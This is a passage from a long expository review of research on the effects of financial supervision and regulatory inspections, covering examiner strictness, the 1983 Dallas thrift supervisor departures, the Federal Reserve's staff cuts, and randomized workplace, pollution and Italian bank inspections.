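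Reserve Banks have no legal duty to supervise their largest companies more closely, but they may do so because their managers can pay attention to only a limited number of companies. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) tested this idea in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, the working-paper version of their 2020 article, using the supervisory hours that Reserve Bank staff recorded from 2006 to 2014. Their top-ranked group includes the five largest companies in each district and any others close in size to the fifth. These companies received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity, performance and ratings would predict.

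To see whether the extra attention mattered, Hirtle and colleagues calculated each company's propensity score, the probability that a company with its characteristics would be top-ranked. The characteristics included size, number of legal entities, share of local deposits, mix of assets, type of charter and whether the shares traded publicly. They left out bad loans and profits because supervision might have changed them. They then matched each top-ranked company with the two lower-ranked companies in other districts that had the closest scores. On average, the top-ranked companies stood fourth in their districts and their matches about eleventh. The very largest companies had no suitable match, so they were excluded.

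From 1991 to 2014, the top-ranked companies' share of bad loans was 0.48 percentage points lower than that of their matches, a difference of about 25%. Hirtle and colleagues put the overall range at 15 to 25%. The gap appeared mainly during industry downturns. The top-ranked companies' earnings were also about 40% less volatile, while their profits were similar and their growth did not differ significantly.

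The evidence on earnings volatility is stronger than the evidence on bad loans. The difference in earnings volatility is significant at the 5% level with or without controls for conditions in each district. The 0.48-point difference in bad loans is significant only at the 10% level without those controls. With them, the p-value is 0.16, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

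Those district controls matter because top-ranked companies with a suitable match tend to come from districts with smaller banks, where the economy may also be calmer. Hirtle and colleagues therefore added companies ranked sixth to fifteenth and matched them in the same way. They then compared how much top-ranked companies outperformed their matches with how much lower-ranked companies in the same district outperformed theirs. A calm local economy should help both groups, so it cannot easily explain a difference between them.

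The advantages of being a leading local bank are harder to rule out. A bank with little competition can earn good profits without taking big risks, and its owners have more to lose if it fails. Economists call the value of such a position franchise value, and it could make top-ranked companies safer even if supervisors spent no extra time on them.

Matching on local deposit share deals with part of this. Hirtle and colleagues also matched on recent profits, growth and the ratio of a company's market value to the accounting value of its equity, which should be higher when investors see a valuable franchise. The top-ranked companies still had fewer bad loans and steadier earnings. But good supervision might itself raise a company's market value, so matching on this ratio may control for part of the effect. Hirtle and colleagues concede that franchise value and market competition could explain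 some of the reduction in risk.

Another reason for caution is that, of the three instruments Eisenbach and colleagues used, district rank gave the largest estimate of what extra hours achieve. One would expect this if top-ranked companies were also safer for reasons unrelated to supervision, although the difference could be due to chance.

A better test would follow the same company as it entered or left the top-ranked group, but such moves are rare, with 96% of top-ranked companies keeping their status from one quarter to the next. Companies that do move have often merged or grown unusually quickly or slowly, which could change their risk regardless of oversight.

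Hirtle and colleagues also used top rank as an instrument for hours. They estimated that 20% more hours reduces earnings volatility by about 9% and lowers the risk of default as much as adding equity worth about 1.6% of assets would. If franchise value explains part of the gap between top-ranked companies and their matches, the true effect of hours is smaller.

### Drawing a strict examiner

Examiners also differ as individuals, and researchers have long studied similar differences among judges. Some judges release more defendants before trial than others. If courts assign cases roughly at random, a defendant's chance of release depends partly on which judge they happen to get. Researchers can then estimate the effect of release by comparing defendants assigned to lenient judges with those assigned to strict ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) describe this leniency design and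 give other examples, such as doctors, patent examiners and loan officers.

Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, applied the idea to 2,272 lead examiners and 13,020 bank examinations between 1998 and early 2020. Agarwal and coauthor Seru had also worked on the rotation study. Within a state, agencies rotate lead examiners and their teams among the banks, subject to workload and qualifications.

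The researchers first predicted each rating from the bank's finances, its state and the date. If an examiner gave a 3 where the prediction was 2.4, the difference of 0.6 could reflect strictness, or it could reflect a problem that only the examiner had seen. To separate the two, they measured an examiner's strictness as

average of (actual rating − predicted rating) over the examiner's other examinations.

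The measure leaves out the current bank because a hidden problem there, which would affect the bank's later performance, could also make the examiner look strict. The researchers then used this measure as an instrument for the current rating.

The design works only if strict and lenient examiners in the same state and quarter receive, on average, the same kinds of banks. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant relationship between an examiner's strictness and the bank's measured condition. To check for hidden differences, they looked at how loans made before the examination performed in the following quarter, and again found no relationship with strictness. Banks that had just had a strict examiner also did not tend to get another.

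Examiners differ substantially in strictness. After correcting for noise, an examiner one standard deviation stricter than average gives ratings about 0.135 points worse. Since ratings are whole numbers, this is like rating about one bank in seven one grade worse. Of the banks that would otherwise get a 2, an estimated 4.2% get a 3 or worse because of who examined them.

When a stricter examiner makes a rating one point worse, the bank's capital ratio rises by about 1.8 percentage points within a year, and its loan growth falls by 9.7 percentage points. Its next rating also improves by 0.6 points, which suggests that banks respond by becoming safer. The effects on capital and lending last for two to three years. These local effects apply to banks whose rating depends on which examiner they get. The effect on bad loans was not significant, but most of those loans predated the examination,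 so the study does not show whether strict examiners prevent losses.

The fall in lending could be consistent with the rotation study, which found no change in loan growth under federal examiners. In the later data, federal and state examiners' ratings differ by only 0.07 points on average. At 9.7 points of loan growth per rating point, that difference would reduce growth by about 0.7 points, which the study could easily miss, especially when the other agency takes over at the next examination.

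A strict examiner may change a bank through advice and private demands as well as through the rating. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates include all of these effects. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of strict examiners than about the effect of changing a rating alone.

The design also relies on monotonicity, the assumption that a stricter examiner would never give a bank a better rating than a more lenient one would. This can fail if examiners care about different things. Suppose Ann is strict about capital and Bob is strict about management, and Ann is stricter overall. A bank with plenty of capital and poor managers may get a worse rating from Bob. The calculation treats Ann as the stricter examiner for every bank, so it gives this bank's response the wrong sign.

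*Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to take this problem seriously, because it finds that examiners disagree about how much weight each part of the rating deserves even when they agree on the parts. An earlier version, which had a different title, shows that the distribution of ratings shifts in the expected direction as examiners become stricter, but the researchers accept that they cannot test monotonicity directly. The overall results could still be about right if banks like the one in the example are uncommon, but nobody knows how common they are.

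Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in the ratings of bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. Some examiners were persistently stricter than others, and companies with unexpectedly harsh ratings lent less and held more capital. These results are weaker evidence that strictness changed the companies' behavior, because an unexpectedly harsh rating may reflect bad news that only the examiner knew. Tomy notes that these unexplained differences in ratings mix examiners' judgment with omitted information and random error. The leniency design avoids much of this problem by measuring each examiner's strictness from their ratings of other banks.

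Comparing strict and lenient examiners also misses any effect shared by all banks in a state. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks held more capital and increased lending more slowly where ratings were less predictable, even after controlling for each bank's latest rating. If banks become cautious because they might draw a strict examiner, even those that draw a lenient one have already changed their behavior.

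### How much the rules can show

All four designs link more or stricter oversight to some sign of greater caution or lower risk. Because the designs have different weaknesses, this shared result is some evidence that oversight has that effect. For example, local market power might explain why top-ranked companies have steadier earnings, but it cannot explain why the same bank reports more capital after a federal examination. The results on the drawbacks of oversight are less consistent. Strict individual examiners reduce lending, while extra hours have no clear effect on it.

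| Rule | Treatment | Main assumption | Weakest point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State and federal agencies take turns | A stricter agency | Whose turn it is has nothing to do with the bank's condition | Banks leave the rotation when they get into trouble |
| Small, healthy banks can wait longer between examinations | More frequent examinations | Nothing else changes suddenly at the size cutoff | Banks can manage their size, and other rules may change at the same cutoff |
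| The largest companies in a district get more attention | More supervisory hours | Matched companies differ only in the attention they receive | Leading local banks may have more market power and more to lose |
| Agencies rotate lead examiners among banks | A stricter individual examiner | Strict and lenient examiners get similar banks and rank them in a consistent order | Examiners give different weights to different problems |

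## What can be learned when a supervisor suddenly loses staff or is abolished?

Studies that use examiner assignment rules compare banks that all had a working supervisor. To learn what happens when supervision nearly stops, researchers need an accidental disruption, and a useful one occurred in the American South in 1983.

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and mostly lent the money to home buyers. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them, each in its own district. The ninth district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, and its supervisors worked in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texas had wanted the office in Dallas since the 1950s and got it after Arkansas lost influence in Congress. The official reason for the move was that Dallas had one of the country's major airports and was easier to reach.

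*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that the office moved in September 1983, only a few months after the national board approved the plan, and offered its staff little money to relocate. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 quit, including the chief. Almost all of the eleven who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants, and only two were field agents. Those two split the district's 550,000 square miles along the Red River and took responsibility for almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, a supervisor was normally responsible for at most three.

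The district also had examiners, who worked for the national board and did not leave in such numbers. They checked a thrift's books against the rules, but only supervisors could judge what its loans were worth or ask for corrections. Examinations per thrift nevertheless fell by 28% in the year after the move, and most of the remaining ones lasted only part of a day. The treatment was therefore the loss of nearly all supervisors, combined with fewer and shallower examinations. The title of the published version, Kandrac and Schlusche's *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), mentions both supervision and examination.

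The move helps isolate the effect of supervision because it had nothing to do with the health of the district's thrifts, which did not clearly favor or oppose it in a government survey. Federally chartered thrifts also followed nearly identical rules everywhere, so a difference between districts is unlikely to come from regulation.

### How much more risk the thrifts took

Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had just given thrifts much more freedom to invest in risky property. Kandrac and Schlusche added up loans on commercial buildings, loans to buy and develop land, and stakes in subsidiaries that could do what thrifts could not, such as develop housing. At the end of 1982, these investments made up 9.8% of assets at the average federally chartered thrift in the ninth district and 7.3% elsewhere.

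They then applied difference-in-differences to the period from the end of 1981 to the middle of 1985. In simplified form, they estimated

risky share = a + q + γ(N × P) + controls + error,

where a is the thrift's own usual level and q is whatever affected all thrifts in that period. N is 1 for thrifts in the ninth district, and P is 1 from December 1983 onward. So γ is how much more the risky share rose in the ninth district than elsewhere.

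Without controls, γ is 5.0 percentage points of assets. With controls for the local economy and the thrift's finances before the move, it is between 3.3 and 3.6 points. These estimates amount to an increase of between a third and a half over the starting level of 9.8%. They are averages over the period after the move, and the gap kept widening, to more than 7 points by the end of 1985. The average thrift's official net worth in the mid-1980s was only about 3.5% of its assets, so modest losses on the extra investments could have made many thrifts insolvent.

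The ninth district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21% more than the others. Their reported capital was slightly higher, by 0.3 percentage points of assets. But items that could inflate this figure, such as goodwill and deferred losses, rose by 1.3 points, so the capital that could absorb losses fell by about one point.

Kandrac and Schlusche tried several comparisons to see whether something other than supervision could explain the extra risk.

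| Comparison, with all controls | Difference in risky share (points of assets) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thrifts in the ninth district and all other districts | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Thrifts in Arkansas and Missouri | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Thrifts in Texas and the rest of the ninth district | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| Commercial banks in the ninth district and all other districts | about 0.3 | about 0.2 |

The obvious alternative explanation for the rise in risky investment was the fall in oil prices after the boom of the 1970s, since Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. But risky investment rose much more in Arkansas, which was in the ninth district, than in neighboring Missouri, which was not, and oil mattered little in either state. Comparing the ninth district with five other oil states also gave estimates close to the main one. Texas had the worst reputation of any state in the district, but its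 thrifts did not behave measurably differently from thrifts in the district's other states.

The commercial banks serve as a placebo test, a check on a group that the treatment should not have affected. They had different supervisors but could make the same risky investments in the same towns. Kandrac and Schlusche matched them to thrifts by size, capital, deposits, mortgage lending and location, and found no significant increase in the banks' risk.

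They describe the estimates for commercial banks as a thousand times smaller than those for thrifts, but they have probably confused the units. The printed standard error is 0.002. If it were in percentage points, it would be about 400 times smaller than the standard error for thrifts, even though the samples are roughly the same size. The figures are more likely fractions, which makes the estimates 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, as in the table. That is about a tenth of the effect on thrifts, so the placebo test still supports the study, though less strongly.

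Another set of averages is harder to dismiss, because it shows risky property growing faster in the ninth district than in the neighboring Atlanta district before any supervisors quit. Between the start of the sample and the end of 1982, about nine months before the first departures, risky property rose from 7.5% to 9.8% of assets in the ninth district and from 7.9% to 8.2% in Atlanta. A few extreme thrifts or new arrivals could explain the difference, since the risky share varied far more between thrifts in the ninth district than elsewhere. Kandrac and Schlusche also report that the trends were parallel before the move once they allow for each thrift's usual level. Still, the raw averages leave some doubt about whether the ninth district would have followed the others if its supervisors had stayed.

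### What happened when supervisors came back

At the beginning of 1986, the national board arranged for other districts to lend the ninth district 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. One supervisor later testified to the Senate that examinations more than tripled from their 1985 number and that many thrifts had their first full examination in two or three years. The gap in risky investment stopped growing at about the same time.

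This is good evidence for the study, because most rival explanations for the rise in risk would not predict that it would stop just then. The exception is oil prices, which fell by more than half in the first months of 1986. That fall would have discouraged property investment in Texas and Louisiana regardless of supervision. Extending the comparison of Arkansas with Missouri through 1986 would help to tell the two explanations apart.

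The visitors also came from the districts that served as the comparison group. Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in an earlier version of *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, note that ten of the other eleven districts sent staff, while San Francisco kept its own because of growing trouble in California. If the districts that sent staff became a little riskier while their supervisors were away, that increase would account for part of the narrowing.

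### Manela's objections

The economist Asaf Manela discussed the study at a conference. In his slides, also titled *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), he called the main finding "quite convincing" but raised some objections.

Manela worried mainly that an area as large as the ninth district could have suffered other shocks at the same time. Manela argued that state-chartered thrifts in the same places would be a better comparison group than commercial banks, and that comparing thrifts within the same city would be better still.

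State-chartered thrifts would probably not work as a comparison group. Most had federal deposit insurance, and those answered to the same two field agents as well as to a state regulator, so they had also lost most of their supervision. If both kinds of thrift took more risk as a result, comparing them would show little or no effect. Manela's other suggestion, to compare thrifts on either side of the district's border, avoids this problem. The comparison of Arkansas with Missouri is similar, but two whole states can still differ in many ways.

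Manela also pointed out that the results on failures do not use difference-in-differences. Too few thrifts had failed before 1983 to allow this. Kandrac and Schlusche instead estimated how strongly risky investments predicted failure in the other eleven districts, then applied that relationship to the extra risk in the ninth. They concluded that the loss of supervisors raised the chance of failure by about 5 percentage points, from 26%, and caused roughly 24 extra failures that cost the insurance fund $5.4 billion.

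The count of 24 extra failures requires applying the 5-point increase to all of the nearly 500 thrifts in the ninth district, most of which had state charters and were not in the study of risk-taking. Five percent of the district's 167 federally chartered thrifts is about eight. The extra failures among state-chartered thrifts may well have happened, but the count of 24 assumes that these thrifts responded in the same way as the federally chartered ones.

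Failures in the ninth district were also the most expensive, costing an average of 81% of the failed thrifts' assets, weighted by size, between 1983 and 1990, compared with 36% in the next most expensive district. The district's failed thrifts were about three times as likely as failed thrifts elsewhere to have been below the minimum net worth a year before they failed, which suggests that supervisors were slow to close them. Commercial bank failures in the same area were not unusually expensive, so a bad local economy cannot easily explain the whole difference. But Kandrac and Schlusche compared the thrifts with all failed commercial banks, not just those that resembled thrifts, and a collapse in property prices may have hurt thrifts more.

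Manela's remaining question was whether the results apply only to managers "staring into the abyss". The owners of a nearly insolvent thrift have little left to lose, so they have good reason to gamble with insured deposits. Supervisors may therefore matter much more at such a thrift than at a healthy one.

Kandrac and Schlusche tested whether the effect depended on a thrift's net worth and found no significant difference. The estimated effect shrank by 0.3 points for each extra point of net worth, with a standard error of 0.5. But the test is weak, because the 95% confidence interval includes a shrinkage of 1.3 points, which would eliminate the effect at a thrift with net worth of about 3.5% of assets, slightly less than the district's average. The whole industry was also in poor shape and had just been allowed to make unfamiliar investments, so a well-capitalized bank that lost its supervisor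 today might respond much less.

The study appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2021 with the same main conclusions, and no published reply seems to have challenged it.

### One district is one event

Manela's worry about regional shocks also affects how much statistical confidence the study deserves. Kandrac and Schlusche grouped thrifts by county when calculating their standard errors. This allows for shocks shared by thrifts in the same county, but it treats counties as independent of one another, even though the supervisors all quit at once in a single district.

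Suppose each district has its own shock to risky lending, such as a local building craze. Write s₉ for the shock in the ninth district and s̄ for the average shock in the other eleven. Then

estimate = γ + (s₉ − s̄) + noise.

Adding thrifts to the sample reduces the noise but does not change the term in parentheses. With a million thrifts in each district, a researcher would know exactly how much more the risky share had risen in the ninth district, but not how much of that was due to the missing supervisors. A district's own shock could bias this estimate in either direction, unlike selection on risk, which biases estimates in a predictable direction.

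A common way to judge how serious this is would be to reshuffle the districts. The researcher pretends that Atlanta lost its supervisors in 1983 and calculates γ for Atlanta, then does the same for Chicago, and so on through all twelve. If the move to Dallas had no effect, and each district was equally likely to have the biggest shock, the ninth district would still come out on top one time in twelve. The smallest p-value this test can give is therefore

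1/12 ≈ 8.3%,

however many thrifts are in the data. That is a calculation from the number of districts, and the 2018 version does not report such a test. By contrast, the main estimate with all controls is more than four times its county-based standard error, which would normally mean a p-value well below 0.1%.

The 8% figure does not mean that the effect is probably due to chance. The test uses only the ranking of the effects, not their size. If the eleven pretend effects all lay within one point of zero, a real one of 3.3 points would stand out much more than its rank suggests. But to get a smaller p-value from that gap, a researcher has to assume something about how district shocks are usually distributed, and eleven examples provide little evidence about that. The test also leaves out what happened when supervisors returned.

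A researcher could subtract the change at commercial banks from the change at thrifts in every district, which would remove any shock that hit both. But there would still be only twelve differences to rank, and the p-value could therefore not fall below 1/12. Reaching a p-value of 5% would require at least twenty districts or a second accident somewhere else, so in this kind of research another event helps more than another thousand banks. If two unrelated districts lost their supervisors in different decades and each ranked first of twelve, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1/144, or 0.7%.

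### Three other shocks

There have been other sudden changes in supervision, but they changed different things.

In July 2011, the Dodd-Frank Act abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had a reputation for leniency, and transferred its powers to the OCC and the FDIC. The change affected about a tenth of all US deposit-taking institutions. Supervision became tighter, so the treatment is almost the reverse of what happened in Dallas. Granja and Leuz (2017), in *The Death of a Regulator*, found that banks formerly under the OTS became more likely to admit losses on their loans and replaced more of their directors. Their new supervisors also pressed them to rate risks better and collect more information about borrowers.

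Surprisingly, these banks increased their new loans to small businesses by about 10% compared with other banks in the same county and year, and Granja and Leuz found no sign that loans went bad more often as a result. The increase came from banks with above-average capital, while weaker ones cut back. Studies of strict individual examiners found that lending fell. But the end of the OTS was permanent, whereas a strict examiner may be gone by the next visit, so these banks had more reason to change how they were run.

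Comparing banks within a county controls for the regional shocks that complicate the Dallas study. The weakness is that the treated banks all specialized in home mortgages, the market at the center of the financial crisis, and many were already moving away from it. Granja and Leuz tested whether this shift explains the growth in business lending and concluded that it does not. But they could not observe individual borrowers, so they cannot completely rule out a change in who wanted to borrow.

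Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied a milder change, in which a regulator closed some of its field offices and supervised the affected banks from farther away. According to Manela, those banks paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their capital and became more likely to fail than similar banks in the same place and time. The banks still had a supervisor, so the treatment is distance from it. The comparison group was state-chartered commercial banks, which suits this case better than the Dallas case because the office closures affected national banks. But a regulator chooses which offices to close, and it might choose places where it expects little trouble or where banks are already leaving. Several closures in different places are still more informative than one, provided they don't all have the same cause.

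Bisetti (2023), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, studied a change that reduced off-site surveillance of small banks. In this kind of surveillance, supervisors monitor a bank through its reports without visiting. The affected banks lost about 1% of their value on one measure, apparently because shareholders had to do more of the monitoring themselves. This suggests that supervision can benefit a bank's owners, but it doesn't establish whether supervision makes the bank less likely to fail.

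All four studies suggest that oversight does something useful, but the Dallas case remains the closest of them to switching supervision off.

### The Federal Reserve's cuts

The staff cuts now under way at the US Federal Reserve look at first sight like a much larger version of the Dallas accident. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced that the division of supervision and regulation would shrink by about 30%. A staff memo quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) gives the target as roughly 350 employees by the end of 2026, down from an authorized total of nearly 500. The Fed planned to make the cuts mainly through attrition, retirements and payments to people who left voluntarily.

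The Fed does not seem to have published a newer headcount, so it is unclear how far the cut has gone, though the deadline is only weeks away. Another memo in June 2026 reorganized the division into four groups from July 12 but did not mention job cuts, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks*.

The 30% figure is also a poor measure of the treatment. It counts authorized positions, some of which may already have been empty. It also covers only the central division in Washington, whereas the twelve Reserve Banks employ most bank examiners, so the examiners assigned to a given bank might not have changed.

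Michael Barr, a Fed governor who opposed the cuts, predicted that they would slow supervisors down and lead to fewer findings and enforcement actions (Rugaber and Sweet, 2025). Findings may well fall, but that would not show that the staff cuts were the cause, because the Fed has also told examiners to pay less attention to procedures and paperwork that pose no material risk. American Banker's *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight* reported in November 2025 that examiners must also rely on other agencies' examinations wherever possible. Both instructions would reduce findings even if nobody had left.

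The rules changed over the same period. Bowman's (2026) testimony to Congress, *Supervision and regulation*, lists a simpler capital requirement open to more small banks, which now have four quarters instead of two to return to compliance. It also lists changes to a capital rule for the largest banks, revised stress tests and proposals to rewrite capital requirements more broadly. The Dallas study avoided mixing the effects of supervision with those of rule changes because thrifts in all twelve districts had the same new freedoms.

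It would be hard to find a comparison group for banks the Fed supervises. Banks outside its reach would be the natural choice, but a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee refers to a 20% staff cut at another federal bank regulator in April 2025. Ratings would also be an unreliable measure of how well banks are managed. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, a sharp rise from 2024, but the Fed changed the rating system in between, so the banks may be no better managed than before.

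A researcher could still learn something from uneven departures. If some banks lost half of their supervisory team while similar banks lost nobody, comparing them would hold the national rules constant. But voluntary departures may not produce random shortages, because managers may quickly replace people at the banks that worry them most. The study would also need records of how many supervisors were assigned to each bank.

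The Fed's new map of supervisory regions may be more useful to researchers than its job cuts. Berry reported that the five planned regions will follow state lines, each under one leader. Studies of district rank have struggled because companies rarely enter or leave the group of the largest in their district. Redrawing the borders could change many companies' ranks at once without any change at the companies themselves. If the new regional leaders also give their largest companies extra attention, researchers could compare companies of the same size that moved up or down the ranking. Those companies would face the same national rules, and their local market power would not have changed.

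## Do randomized inspections settle the question?

A lottery among individual firms avoids bias from the regional shocks that complicate the Dallas study. Safety agencies in the United States and a pollution regulator in India have chosen some inspections by lottery, and the Bank of Italy has used a selection rule that is fairly close to random.

A lottery also removes selection on risk, including selection based on inspectors' private concerns. Without a lottery, regression and matching can give "highly inaccurate results" for workplace inspections, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014).

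But randomizing inspections does not improve the outcome data or stop inspected firms from affecting uninspected ones. The results also apply only to the kinds of firms that took part and to inspections that did not target a particular problem.

### Workplace safety

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection from 1996 to 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. They matched each inspected workplace with a control in the same industry and region, choosing the one closest in number of employees if several qualified.

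The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the controls. There was some evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

In testimony to Congress about the study, David Levine (2012), who is not the Levine of the cross-country banking studies, explained how ordinary comparisons can be biased in either direction. Selection on risk can make inspections look harmful, because inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint. But injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone visits, so a researcher who compares the same workplace before and after an inspection may attribute to the inspection a decline in injuries that would have happened anyway.

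The lottery solved both problems, but injuries were still hard to measure. Inspectors often find a firm's injury log incomplete and order the firm to keep a better one, so recorded injuries can rise while actual injuries fall. In the late 1980s the federal agency, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Levine and colleagues used workers' compensation claims instead of the logs, because an inspection does not change a firm's incentives to record claims.

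The finding of no detectable job loss is only partly reassuring, because the estimated effect on sales is imprecise. The estimate is an increase of 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%. The estimate for payroll is more precise and rules out a fall of more than about 2%.

A much larger federal lottery produced a smaller effect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* summarizes a study, by the same three researchers, of 13,251 workplaces that entered OSHA's lottery between 2001 and 2010. Most had injury rates two to four times the national average. Over the year of the inspection and the next three, being chosen led to 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

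The 3% figure is the effect of being chosen, which is not quite the effect of being inspected. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and it later inspected 24% of the others. A rough correction divides the effect by the difference between these rates:

3% ÷ (0.80 − 0.24) ≈ 5.4%.

Even when a lottery decides which workplaces are chosen for inspection, researchers' choices can double the estimated effect. Arnold Ventures reports a 4% reduction, adjusting only for chosen workplaces that OSHA did not inspect. It warns that adjusting for inspections in the control group is difficult because they came later. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection led to a 9% reduction over five years. The longer period and a fuller adjustment for inspections in the control group may explain some of the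 difference. The 4% estimate has the advantage that the researchers committed to their method in advance.

The federal study also used injury figures from OSHA's own data, whereas the California study used compensation claims. If inspections led employers to report a larger share of injuries, the true reduction was larger than the measured one.

Levine acknowledges several limits of the California study. It covers only single-site firms with at least ten employees, in one state, and doesn't measure the effects of inspections prompted by complaints or serious accidents. It also doesn't capture the effect of the threat of inspection. If every dangerous workplace in California took more care because it might be selected, the controls improved too, and the comparison would not show that benefit.

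### Random visits and chosen visits

An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, shows how much can depend on who picks the firms to inspect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment, which was run with the state's pollution regulator on a sample of 960 highly polluting plants. A lottery assigned 481 plants to a treatment group that would get extra inspections and left the other 479 to be inspected as usual. According to J-PAL, a research center that runs such experiments, each plant in the treatment group was sure of one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each remaining quarter, or about three a year on average. The treatment group ended up with more than twice as many inspections as the other plants.

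Yet these plants complied with the pollution limits only slightly more often. Duflo and colleagues attribute the small effect to poor targeting rather than to inspections themselves, because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own visits did. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits.

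The researchers built a model of how the regulator chooses which plants to inspect and used the experiment to estimate its main parameters. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

Random and chosen inspections are different estimands. Let τᵢ (tau) be the amount by which a visit would cut pollution at plant *i*, and let pᵢ be the chance that the regulator visits that plant. A random visit achieves the average of τ. A visit chosen by the regulator achieves, on average,

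average τ + Cov(p, τ) ÷ average p.

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if the regulator tends to inspect where a visit does the most good. This covariance is the value of the regulator's discretion. A lottery estimates the average of τ but not the covariance.

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 plants, 10 of which are heavy polluters. A visit to a heavy polluter cuts emissions by 40 tonnes, while a visit to any other plant cuts them by 1 tonne. A second visit to the same plant has no further effect. The regulator can make 20 visits and has enough information to identify 7 of the 10 heavy polluters.

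| How the 20 visits are assigned | Heavy polluters visited for the first time | Other plants visited for the first time | Total cut (tonnes) | Cut per visit (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By lottery, with no other inspections | 2 | 18 | 98 | 4.9 |
| By the regulator | 7 | 13 | 293 | 14.7 |
| By a regulator with perfect information | 10 | 10 | 410 | 20.5 |
| By lottery, after the regulator's own 20 visits | 0.6 | 15.4 | 39.4 | 2.0 |

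The regulator misses three of the worst plants, but its visits still cut emissions by three times as much as random ones, as in the Gujarat simulations. The last row is closest to the actual experiment, because the random visits in Gujarat were added to the regulator's own. In that row, the regulator has already dealt with most of the heavy polluters, so an extra random visit cuts emissions by only 2 tonnes. A researcher who used this figure as the value of an inspection would underestimate the effect of the regulator's existing visits by a factor of seven.

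The threefold advantage in Gujarat is less secure than the result of the lottery itself. The experiment did not randomly assign plants to regulators with and without discretion, so the estimate depends on the model being right about how the regulator and the plants behave. The state could test discretion directly by randomizing the budget instead of the visits. It could give extra inspectors to half of its districts, chosen by lottery, and let the inspectors decide where to go. Comparing the districts would then measure the effect of inspections as regulators use them, though this would require many districts.

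Inspections chosen at inspectors' discretion can also be less effective than random ones. The covariance would be negative if inspectors avoided plants with powerful owners, or spent their time on firms that no visit could improve. In workplace safety, risk seems to be a decent guide to where inspections help. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would prevent the most, and that inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

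The Gujarat result suggests caution in reading many of the American bank studies too. The size threshold, for example, gives a healthy bank an extra examination because of its assets, not because anyone is worried about it. If examiners have useful private information, the extra hours they choose to spend at a bank may achieve more than the extra hours a rule imposes. Banks may be different, though, because a bank rated 5 may be beyond rescue, while an examiner might still turn around a bank rated 3.

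### Who pays the auditor

The same four researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat, about who the inspector works for. Plants there normally hired and paid private auditors to check their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figure was typically higher.

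For two years, plants in the treatment group could not choose their auditor. According to a 2012 draft, each plant got one at random, a central fund paid the fee, and other inspectors repeated a random selection of the measurements. Auditors in this group reported more truthfully, and the plants responded by polluting less.

The repeated measurements, or backchecks, gave the researchers a record of pollution that did not depend on the auditors they were studying. With only the audit reports, they might have concluded that the reform made pollution worse, because auditors report higher emissions when they are more honest.

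The treatment combined random assignment of auditors, central payment and the threat of a backcheck, so comparing the groups cannot show which of these caused most of the effect. The comparison also doesn't estimate the effect of having an audit, because the control plants had auditors too. The experiment is better evidence that an overseer's incentives matter than that more oversight helps.

### The Bank of Italy's selection rule

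The closest thing to randomized bank inspections comes from Italy. In *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019, revised 2020) studied full inspections of mutual banks, which are small local lenders, between 2010 and 2017. A team of about five inspectors arrived without warning and stayed for 66 days on average. They could read a bank's internal documents and its emails with borrowers.

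Each year the Bank of Italy excluded the roughly 148 mutual banks that passed its standard tests and kept about 143 as eligible for inspection. The eligible banks had more bad loans and less capital than the excluded ones. A computer then ranked the eligible banks using a secret formula based on their organization, location, last inspection and filed reports. Inspectors visited about 77 of them but not the other 66 or so, because each part of the country had too few staff. The study compares the eligible banks that were inspected with those that were not.

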